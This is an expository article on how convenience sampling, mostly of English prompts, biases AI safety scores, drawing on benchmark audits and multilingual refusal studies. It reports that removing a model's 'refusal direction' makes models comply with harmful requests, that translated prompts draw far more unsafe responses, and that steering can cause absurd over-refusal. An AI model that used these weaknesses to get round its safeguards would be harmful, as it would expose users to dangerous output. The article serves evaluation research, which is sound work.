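# Convenience sampling in AI safety evaluation and the failures it hides

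## What convenience sampling is and how it distorts a safety score

Convenience sampling means choosing test items, testers or settings because they are easy to get, rather than because they represent what the result will be used to judge. The term comes from survey research. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) defines it as sampling in which the main consideration is "the ease with which potential participants can be located or recruited". Its standard example is the psychology experiment on undergraduates.

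People who test AI systems have a similar habit. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves unsafely, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or encouraging a user to harm themselves. Evaluators build most of these tests from English prompts, well-known kinds of harm, chat conversations and published datasets. Other people then read the result as a fact about the model in general. Whether that is justified depends largely on how the evaluators chose the test items.

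### From prompt to score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the procedure. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but a safety test follows much the same steps.

The evaluator decides what to measure and collects test items, which in a safety test are usually requests the model ought to refuse. The evaluator turns each item into a prompt, fixes the settings (such as how much randomness the model may use) and sends the prompt to the model. Each attempt at an item is called a trial, and evaluators often run several per item because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Each response is then labelled safe or unsafe. People can do the labelling, but in large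 tests it is usually done by a model judge, a second language model instructed to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Finally, the evaluator averages the results. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe response, so 15 unsafe responses to 500 harmful prompts give a rate of 3%. A model could score 0% by refusing everything, so careful evaluators also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

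Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that attack success depends on what the attacker can do, how many attempts they get, who or what judges the responses, and which defences are running. For example, if a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Automation also narrows what evaluators test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating scoring favours whatever a machine can score easily, and it advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That check can reveal inaccurate scoring but not prompts that nobody thought to include, so evaluators need to examine their choice of prompts separately.

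### Target population, sampling frame and coverage error

The target population of a safety claim is all the inputs, users and settings that the claim covers. "This model is safe to release to the public" covers every language, every kind of user, and the model's work as an agent, when it acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or email. "This model refuses to give weapons instructions in English chat" has a much smaller target population, so a test that is inadequate for the broad claim may be good enough for this one.

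The sampling frame is the list or source from which evaluators draw their items. It might be a published dataset, a log of past conversations, or the output of red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave unsafely. Coverage error occurs when the frame leaves out part of the target population.

The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, a glossary entry for survey researchers, also treats entries that lie outside the target population or appear more than once as defects in a frame. The equivalents in a safety dataset would be requests that no real person would make, or forty rewordings of one question. An evaluator can find and remove those by looking through the dataset, but can't find missing items that way. Baker and colleagues suggest "exclusion bias" as a better name for cases where most of the target population never had a chance of selection.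 A few hundred English chat prompts, offered as evidence about everything a model will ever do, seem to fit that description.

A stratum is one defined part of the target population, such as medical questions in Swahili. Strata in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models, are easy to leave out because few ready-made prompts exist. Translating an English dataset partly fills this gap. A localised prompt goes further than a translated one because its writer also changes the people, institutions and circumstances to fit another country.

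### How evaluators choose their items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets for language models, and recorded how their makers selected the items. Many used several methods. The table lists the paper's categories, puts stratified sampling on its own line, and adds invented examples from safety testing.

| Method | How the evaluator selects items | A safety test that does this |
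|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Takes data that is readily accessible | Reuses a published list of harmful English requests |
| Targeted | Defines the space of possible items and picks strategically within it | Writes twenty prompts for each of twelve kinds of harm |
| Criterion | Filters a larger set by stated rules | Keeps logged conversations that mention a prescription drug |
| Random | Defines the space and lets chance pick | Draws 500 conversations by lottery from a month of logs |
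| Stratified | Divides the space into strata and lets chance pick within each | Draws 100 conversations by lottery in each of five languages |

Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, stratified sampling, or both, and more than a quarter used convenience sampling.

In a random sample, also called a probability sample, every unit in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection (Bailey and Brick, 2024, *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*). Those known chances justify a margin of error. Targeted and criterion sampling can often cover a wider range of cases than a small random sample would, but they don't provide known chances of selection. The average over a targeted set depends on how many prompts its makers wrote for each kind of harm. If they wrote twenty prompts each for fraud and nerve agents, the two count equally in the average,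 regardless of how often users ask about each.

Borrowed items also reflect the purposes of whoever first wrote them. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict its performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. The score alone would not show this limitation. A list of harmful requests similarly reflects what worried its compilers at the time and what they knew how to write.

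Convenience samples are still useful, because even one unsafe response shows that the model can fail, wherever the prompt came from. The problem arises when an evaluator uses such a sample to conclude that unsafe responses are rare.

### Why a bigger test does not repair a bad frame

Suppose that 80% of an assistant's use is in English and 20% is in other languages, and that harmful requests divide in the same way. The assistant fails, in the sense of giving an unsafe response, on 1% of the harmful requests in English and on 11% of the others. The language gap, the attack success rate in another language minus the rate in English, is therefore ten points. The true overall rate is

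0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

Suppose one evaluator tests 10,000 English prompts and gets a result of about 1%, with a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 0.2 points. Another tests 200 prompts drawn at random from all harmful requests and gets about 3%, plus or minus 2.4 points. The larger test looks far more precise, but its interval is not close to the right answer.

About one time in seventeen, the small random test will find two failures or fewer, making its result at least as low as the English-only one. But its errors fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as the sample grows, while the English-only test stays two points too low at any size. By mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, which counts both bias and random scatter, the 10,000 English prompts are about as accurate as 73 prompts drawn at random from the whole population.

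The margin of 0.2 points is right for the rate in English but wrong for a claim about all users. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the broader set of similar questions. The broader figure needs a wider interval because the benchmark includes only some of the questions it could have included. Even the wider interval covers only questions *similar* to those in the benchmark, so it makes no allowance for languages or settings that the benchmark lacks.

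Baker and colleagues recount that in 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. George Gallup's poll, which filled quotas of different kinds of people, predicted the right one. They add that people tend to forget the *Digest* had picked the winner in every election from 1920 until then. A bad sampling method can give correct answers for years, so a long run of reassuring results is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

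Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how large such errors are. Take a population of N items, of which a sample contains n, and write f for the fraction n/N. Then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The last term, σ, measures how much the items differ, as the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. If every item had the same outcome, σ would be zero and a sample of one would be enough. For a yes-or-no outcome with a failure rate of 3%, σ is about 0.17. The middle term depends only on the fraction of the population sampled, and it falls to zero when the sample is the whole population. The term ρ is the correlation, across the population, between whether an item is in the sample and whether it is a failure. It is negative when failures are less likely than other items to be in the sample.

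To derive the formula, let R be 1 for items in the sample and 0 for the rest, and let G be the outcome. The sample average of G is the population average of R × G divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation requires no statistical assumptions, so the identity holds for any sample, however the evaluator chose it. The outcomes must be correct, though, and if the judge mislabels responses, that adds a separate error.

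In the language example, suppose there are a million harmful requests in all. The English-only test of 10,000 covers 1% of them, so the middle term is about 9.95. An error of minus two points then implies a ρ of only −0.012. Even a correlation that small is enough to turn a true rate of 3% into a measured rate of 1%. Testing all 800,000 English requests would leave the error at two points, because the middle term would drop to 0.5 but ρ would strengthen to about −0.23.

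Random sampling works because it keeps ρ down to roughly 1/√N, so the population size cancels out of the formula and leaves an error of about σ/√n. Without random selection, the population size does not cancel. Using a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, replies from 2.3 million people (also the number of ballots the *Digest* received) would estimate Trump's support no better than a simple random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which collecting more data makes us surer of a wrong estimate.

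An evaluator can't use the identity to correct a score, because calculating ρ requires knowing how the model behaves on the untested items. But the identity does show that anyone who generalises from a convenience sample has to assume ρ is close to zero. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Bailey and Brick accept that a non-random sample may be appropriate when researchers know the population is very homogeneous in the respect they are studying. If the assistant failed on 1% of harmful requests in every language, the English-only test would give the right answer. So the dispute over narrow testing is mostly an empirical one about how much failure rates differ between tested and untested conditions.

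### What a test with no failures can establish

A system can have a failure rate above zero even if a safety test finds no failures, just as an operation can still carry risk after a run of cases without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three, which sets the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's probability at 3/n after n cases without the event, provided that n is above 30. With no failures in 300 trials, the rate could still be about 1%.

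Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, where the three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For a service that receives a million such requests a day, an upper limit of 1% allows for up to 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

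The trials also have to be independent draws. Ten attempts at each of 30 prompts are not equivalent to 300 separate prompts, and neither are 300 light rewordings of 30 requests.

More importantly, the bound holds only for the population the evaluator sampled. In the earlier example, a fifth of the assistant's use is in languages other than English. If 300 randomly chosen English prompts draw no unsafe response, the evaluator may conclude that the English rate is probably below 1%, but the test provides no information about the other languages. If the model failed on every request in those languages, the overall rate could be as high as 20.8%, and the English result would be the same. That assumption is probably far too pessimistic, but the reasons for thinking so would have to come from outside the test.

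### Average rate, group rate and worst case

People use safety scores to answer three different questions: how often the model fails overall, how often it fails for a particular group of users or kind of request, and how badly it can fail when someone deliberately searches for failures. A sample that suits one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

The average failure rate in the example is 3%. It can be used to estimate the total number of failures if the sample reflects actual use. It doesn't show which users experience those failures, since a model that fails on 3% of requests in every language has the same average as one that fails on 1% in English and 11% elsewhere.

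Estimating the rate for one group requires enough items from that group. The random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 prompts in other languages, and the estimate for those would be 11% plus or minus nearly 10 points. A stratified sample with 100 prompts from each group would narrow that margin to about 6 points. The evaluator would then have to weight the two results by their shares of use, 80% and 20%, to recover the overall 3%, because a plain average of the 200 labels would give 6%. "Other languages" is itself an average, and its 11% could combine a rate of 5% in the languages that make up four-fifths of those requests with 35% in the rest. About four in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed report scores for subsets, though a breakdown can only show groups that were in the sampling frame.

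Finding a system's worst failures requires a deliberate search. If one request in a million reliably draws out something catastrophic, a random sample of even 20,000 will almost certainly miss it, but a determined attacker may find it. Red-teamers therefore look where they expect failures, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary users meet a failure. A search that finds nothing shows only that those people found nothing with the methods and time they had. NIST's ARIA programme divides its testing partly along these lines. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, it combines model testing, which checks whether a system performs as advertised, with red-teaming for malicious use and field testing with human users in realistic scenarios.

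Researchers who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what evaluators should do. Some argue that safety tests need much broader samples, because failure rates differ too much between languages, domains and settings for a narrow test to represent the others. Others think that safety training carries over to untested conditions, in which case ρ is small and a convenience sample distorts the score only slightly. A third group would focus on finding the worst case, because they think a rare catastrophe matters more than any average. A fourth would sample from real use and measure what happens to the people who rely on these systems.

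## The case that safety tests sample too narrowly

People who think the sample is the main problem point to the limits on what a test can discover. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that benchmark makers fix a list of harms, attack types and settings in advance, and that everyone who later runs the benchmark searches that list. On several standard benchmarks, automated attackers now find more failures than people do, and for less money, but searching the list more thoroughly can't show what is missing from it. Noticing a missing harm usually takes someone who knows the place where it happens.

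Random gaps in test coverage would have little effect on an average. Gaikwad thinks the gaps follow a pattern, because most benchmark makers write in English, live in a few countries and test for the harms they know. In Meng's identity, this pattern would make ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and being a failure, negative rather than close to zero. Bean and colleagues give another reason to expect a negative ρ, which is that developers' methods come to suit a widely used benchmark as they work to improve on it. If developers train a model until it refuses the prompts that everyone tests, it will be least likely to fail on those prompts.

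Gaikwad cites precedents from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early-phase drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Makers of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, researchers reported that the devices showed normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Other researchers had documented the problem in 2005, but their findings did not lead to a fix. The calibration was sound for the people it included but did not reveal errors for anyone else. These examples show how long such an error can last, but not whether AI safety tests have the same fault. The argument that they do rests mainly on audits of what the tests contain.

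### What the audits found

The widest audit of how benchmark makers pick their items is by Bean and colleagues. They searched the papers of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones, and had 29 experts review the rest, which left 445 benchmarks. Of these, 12.3% used only readily accessible data and another 27.0% used such data alongside other methods. Together they make up 39.3%, more than twice the 17.1% that used any random sampling. The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.

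The review covers language-model benchmarks of every kind. Only 8.1% of them concern alignment, the category nearest to safety, and the review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. The 39.3% is also a rough figure. When two reviewers independently coded the sampling methods in 46 of the papers, the sets of methods they ticked overlapped by 37.8% on average, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, random sampling could be the usual practice only if a great many coding errors ran in the same direction.

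In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for language-model safety, published between June 2018 and 17 December 2024, and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, five were each in one other language, and 16 combined English with at least one more. The team started with 44 datasets it had compiled, added 51 that people suggested after it advertised the list on Twitter and Reddit, and found 49 more by following references. This collection is itself something of a convenience sample, and it could easily miss a Hausa dataset that no English-speaking researcher cites. Röttger and colleagues accept that they probably missed some.

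*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and lists 165 of them (85%) as English-only. The catalogue has a single author, and it presumably includes many of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, so the two figures are not independent. Still, the newer figure gives no sign that English has become less dominant.

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted research papers instead. They read nearly 300 papers that had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and appeared at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2020 to 2024. They discarded the 28% unrelated to language-model safety. The table gives their yearly counts, with the last two columns calculated from them.

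| Year | English-only papers | Papers covering other languages | English-only lead | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe the imbalance as growing. The English-only lead did rise from 5 papers to 83, but the English-only share was no higher in 2024 than in 2020. The early percentages are each based on a handful of papers. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. The team chose these venues because it believed they were the most linguistically diverse, so English may well be more dominant at other machine-learning conferences.

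They also found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never name the language studied, whereas every paper on other languages does. To find the sampling frame of a paper that doesn't name its language, readers have to look up its datasets.

Even a multilingual dataset may contain very little in a given language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French, examining each language's portion separately. One dataset's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its makers had released only 300. Four of the Swahili datasets use the same pool of tweets with different labels, so they are not independent tests of a model. The audit found no self-harm or sexual-content items that people had originally written in Hausa or Swahili, and no Hausa self-harm items of any kind, including translations.

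Onuoha and colleagues covered only three languages, and only one person rated each portion. They found original material on misinformation in Swahili, because researchers had built a dataset around an election, but only translations in French. Richer languages therefore don't always have better tests. The tests available in a language seem to depend partly on what researchers there wanted to study.

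Where the items come from matters as well as their language. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the 144 datasets were hand-written, mostly by the people who published them, and that very few contain natural conversations between users and models. Sixteen of the twenty organisations that produced the most datasets are American. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 (57.6%) took some or all of their items from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023.

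Röttger and colleagues read the rise in reuse as a sign of "growing maturity", and researchers in a settled field do share materials. But a team that samples from an older dataset also inherits its sampling frame. If ten datasets borrow from the same list of English requests, together they cover only what that list covers, plus whatever their makers add.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether their makers knew in advance what they were looking for. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, for instance with a fixed set of attack prompts or with sentence templates that swap one demographic group for another. Another 33 search for new examples of an anticipated type of failure. Only seven look for risks that testers had overlooked or that nobody had foreseen. Of the 210 benchmarks, 89% use fixed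 data and 68% test a single exchange rather than a longer conversation.

An evaluator who chooses carefully among known risks isn't convenience sampling, but the sampling frame is still limited to risks that researchers had already thought of. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

The percentages warrant some caution because of how the team chose the 210 benchmarks. It searched major conferences and preprints for papers in English, then coded benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns. That stopping rule is suited to identifying kinds of weakness, but not to estimating how common each is. Yu and colleagues call their exact counts indicative.

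### Why evaluators sample this way

Even a careful team can sample too narrowly. Suppose a small team has written a few hundred harmful requests in English and now wants to cover Hausa.

A team that wants to test a model in Hausa as well as English first faces the cost of hiring people. It can write the English prompts itself, but for Hausa it needs translators and someone who knows how a Hausa speaker would actually make such a request. Machine translation is far cheaper. Onuoha and colleagues report that the makers of UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for African languages, used the same process to translate English material into Hausa and Swahili. One native speaker of each language checked twenty sampled pairs. On an automatic quality measure, the Swahili versions of the benchmark's policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa versions 66.37, below the makers' own threshold of 70. The makers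 released the Hausa material anyway.

Money is one constraint on checking labels properly. Another is that several people have to read the same abusive material, and some dataset makers limit this to protect their annotators. Onuoha and colleagues accept that as a good reason, but point out that the limit most affects languages with few annotators to share the work.

Next, the team has to label the model's responses in Hausa. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys a large archive of language-processing papers as it stood in November 2025 and finds 650 that mention model judges. Only 33 of those used a judge in a multilingual or low-resource setting, and only four of the 33 dealt with safety or toxicity. It reports that judges are less consistent in low-resource languages and often overrate performance there. Model judges are also most tempting in these languages,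 because human experts are scarce.

Onuoha and colleagues report that the model judge agreed with human labels 69.4% of the time in Hausa on the benchmark TukaBench. A judge that disagrees with people on about three responses in ten is hardly reliable enough to tell whether an attack success rate is 1% or 11%. A team that understands this may reasonably decide to report only English results.

The team might instead ask a model to write the prompts. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this with translation tests in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts for each pair of languages, telling them to vary the topic, length and style. The texts had a narrower vocabulary than human-written ones. In Bemba and Aymara, two low-resource languages, each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled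 another model's. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts heavily repeated the same phrases.

These habits affected the results. Each model ranked first on the test it had both written and scored when results were averaged over translations from four languages into English. Part of this advantage came from the scoring. When an independent program scored the translations, writing the test raised a model's average rank among the three by only 0.1 to 0.2 places, compared with 0.3 to 0.55 when the model also did the scoring. *Silencer* (2025) also describes a bias in model-generated benchmarks, which it attributes to several factors.

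Xu and colleagues worked mainly on translation and did not measure harmful requests. A model asked to write 500 harmful requests would probably also repeat itself and phrase them more uniformly than real users do. If so, the 500 prompts would be less varied than their number suggests. They might also be unusually easy for that model to recognise and refuse, though this is a guess.

The cheapest option is to leave out Hausa and run an existing dataset. This also has a scientific appeal, because a developer who wants to show that a model is safer than last year's, or than a competitor's, has to run the same test on both. Each team that uses a dataset adds results for the next team to compare against, which makes the dataset more useful whatever it leaves out.

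Röttger and colleagues found that the developers of 29 leading models as of July 2024 had reported results on only 14 open safety datasets between them. The five most popular dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review appeared in 2023 or later. Solanke catalogues 195 benchmarks and puts only 7 in the "Popular" tier. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations. Solanke also warns that comparisons of attack success rates are less exact than they look, because evaluators calculate the rates differently. For example, some count every success, while others count only distinct strategies.

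Röttger and colleagues want developers to adopt more standardised, open safety tests so that people can compare models properly. This would probably improve the comparisons, but if the standard test were in English, every developer's score would leave out people who use other languages, and agreement between the scores would be no evidence about safety for those users. A standard would have to specify which users the test covers as well as which prompts it contains.

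### The reply that a risk of error is not an error

Someone could accept every count in these audits and still deny that safety scores are wrong. A skewed sample creates a risk of error. Whether there is an error depends on how the model behaves on whatever the sample left out. For an English-only test,

measured rate − true overall rate = −(share of harmful requests in other languages) × (language gap),

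In the earlier example, this error is the two points by which the English-only score was too low. If the gap were half a point instead of ten, the error would be 0.1 points. That is smaller than the margin of error on 10,000 English prompts, so the critics' objection would matter little. An audit can show that a test leaves out other languages, but finding the gap requires running the model in those languages.

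The audits also count published tests, which may not be the tests that developers rely on. Of the 29 models that Röttger and colleagues examined, 16 came with safety results, and for 11 of those the developers had used undisclosed data of their own. Private tests may be broader than public ones, but there is some evidence against assuming so. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking models with published system reports and found that 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Developers could have done such work without reporting it.

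A narrow test misleads only people who read too much into it. Bean and colleagues' reviewers judged whether each paper's claims matched the scope of its own definition of what it measured, and answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. The reviewers agreed well with each other on this question. This counts in the benchmark makers' favour, although a paper could pass the check by defining harmlessness broadly and then testing it only in English.

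Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on the missing conditions in a small experiment that took about two hours on a laptop. The prompts came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and were given in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave unsafe responses to none of the 75 English requests and to 35 of the 375 translated ones (9.3%).

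Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The result doesn't depend on that assumption. Eight requests drew an unsafe response in Swahili but not in English, and none did so only in English. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight going that way would be about 1 in 256. Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, had five such requests and none in the other direction, for which the chance would be about 1 in 32.

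The labels are a bigger worry, because a small model judge produced them and no native speaker checked them. The highest rate for Yoruba, 24%, comes from just six responses in one group of 25 requests. If the judge is more likely to label Yoruba text unsafe, it could create a language gap where none exists. Weak model judges discourage evaluators from testing in these languages, and they also make the failures evaluators do find there harder to trust. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, but even that claim may be slightly too strong until speakers of the languages have read the responses.

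The critics can answer that they don't have to prove an error. A developer who describes a model as safe for everyone is making a claim about Hausa speakers, and it seems fair to ask for some evidence. If the developer claims only that the model refuses harmful requests in English, the objection no longer applies. This is a persuasive argument for stating the target population and naming the language, which take little effort. It doesn't by itself show that developers should pay for tests in fifty languages, because that depends on how large the gaps between languages are likely to be.

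Developers might also close a gap without broadening their tests by fixing the failures that users report, which Gaikwad grants works to some extent. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so a failure in Yoruba is less likely to reach anyone who can fix it.

Gaikwad lists three results that would count against the paper's case. An automated attacker working from an English-centred list might find local harms as often as local testers do. The failures that English benchmarks miss might be spread evenly across languages and countries. Developers might learn of incidents in other languages as quickly as they learn of English ones. The laptop experiment bears only on the second possibility, and only for one small model.

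## The case that safety training carries over to untested conditions

A nurse takes blood from the arm because the arm is easy to reach. This convenience sample is a good one because the same blood circulates through the rest of the body. People who defend narrow safety tests can argue similarly. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse a fraud request in English and a weapons request in Thai, then an evaluator can learn something about one by testing the other, and the ρ in Meng's identity may be close to zero. Developers already depend on some carry-over, because no training set contains every wording of every harmful request.

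Because a safety score is a rate, it carries over to untested requests only if the shared refusal mechanism also switches on about as reliably for them as for tested ones. The evidence that refusals share a mechanism is much better than the evidence for equal reliability.

### The refusal direction

While a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives an arrow that points from the harmless instructions towards the harmful ones. They computed an arrow at many places inside each model and called the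 one with the most effect on refusals the refusal direction.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models and found a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The test requests did not overlap with those used to find the direction, so the effect was not limited to a few memorised prompts.

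That work was mainly in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated the prompts into 13 other languages and found that removing the English direction weakened refusals in all of them. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, making the models comply with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly every language. Adding a direction strengthened refusals, and in one model it reduced the attack success rate to 0% in most languages.

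It may be too strong to say that refusal has a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. But these directions share a core, and strengthening any of them involves much the same trade-off with over-refusal. The argument that safety training carries over to untested conditions depends only on that shared core.

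These experiments don't show whether a harmful request will activate the mechanism. In a building with one fire bell and a smoke detector on each floor, cutting the bell's wire silences the alarm on every floor and pressing the test button sounds it on every floor, but neither checks the detectors. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues studied, gave unsafe responses to 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba, despite the shared direction.

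Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to harmful and harmless prompts forming less distinct clusters outside English. On their measure of separation, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But weaker separation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama failed on only 3.5% of the German requests even though its separation score was lower in German than in Yoruba.

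### Training in English and testing in other languages

A more direct way to study carry-over is to train a model in one language and test it in others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this for 12 European languages. They started with versions of two Llama models whose refusal behaviour others had already removed, and trained them to prefer refusals over harmful answers. They tested each language with 1,400 harmful prompts. The table shows average attack success rates, with English counted among the high-resource languages.

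| Model and test languages | Before training | Trained in English only | Trained in all 12 | Trained in all but English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, six high-resource | 59.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 8B, six lower-resource | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 70B, six high-resource | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 70B, six lower-resource | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

Training only in English removed most of the failures in other languages, which is probably the best evidence that safety training carries over. Krasnodębska and colleagues nonetheless conclude that English-only training is insufficient. The larger model's results support this. After English-only training, it almost never failed in English but still failed on 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts, so an English test would have been badly misleading. The smaller model's results fit the conclusion less well, because its average failure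 rate was lower after English-only training than after training in all 12 languages. The 12-language training set was also 12 times as large, so the comparison does not separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding data.

The starting models had been through safety training before someone removed its effects, so a little English data may have restored an existing mechanism rather than created a new one. The "lower-resource" languages were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more digital text than Yoruba. The training and test prompts covered the same 14 categories of crime, so the experiment tests carry-over between languages but not between types of harm.

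### One factor behind many refusals

Factor analysis is a way to look for a shared cause using only behaviour. Psychologists developed it to study test results. Pupils who do well in French tend to do well in mathematics, and a single factor, such as general ability, might account for much of that pattern. The analysis starts from the correlations between tests and finds the combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between pupils, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for.

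With only two tests, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them. If r is zero, the eigenvalues are equal and neither factor dominates. If r is 0.5, they are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) treated models as pupils taking a test, with harmful prompts as the questions. They gave 61 model configurations the 315 prompts of MultiJail, a safety dataset, in ten languages, with ten attempts at each. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above their cut-off of 3 for treating a test as measuring one thing. After they allowed for each model's overall safety, responses to prompts about the same harm were barely more correlated than responses to prompts about different harms. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, and cite the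 refusal direction as independent support.

On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. That figure may be too low because they made only one attempt per prompt, so random variation in the responses could have hidden part of a shared factor. When they simulated models with exactly one underlying factor, that factor accounted for 24% of the variation with one attempt per prompt and 73% with ten.

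A bigger problem with inferring a mechanism from the factor is that the analysis describes differences between models, whereas the refusal direction is inside a model. If one company trained its models carefully on each harm separately and another neglected them all, a single factor would appear even if no model had a mechanism shared across harms. The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, made by five companies and run at different settings. Attack success rates for xAI's Grok models ranged from 5.3% to 28.1%, while no other company's exceeded 11.8%, so the factor may partly reflect the difference between Grok and the other models.

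A dominant factor also does not imply similar failure rates. Factor analysis works from correlations, which do not reflect how hard each test is on average. Across the configurations, models responded unsafely to 2.2% of requests for personal information and 13.5% of requests in the child-abuse category. Despite the shared factor, an evaluator who used the first rate to estimate the second would underestimate it by a factor of about six.

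### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in a low-resource language may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and answered anyway. To try to distinguish these explanations, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. Average refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in the ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The models still answered most harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, refusing only 9.8%.

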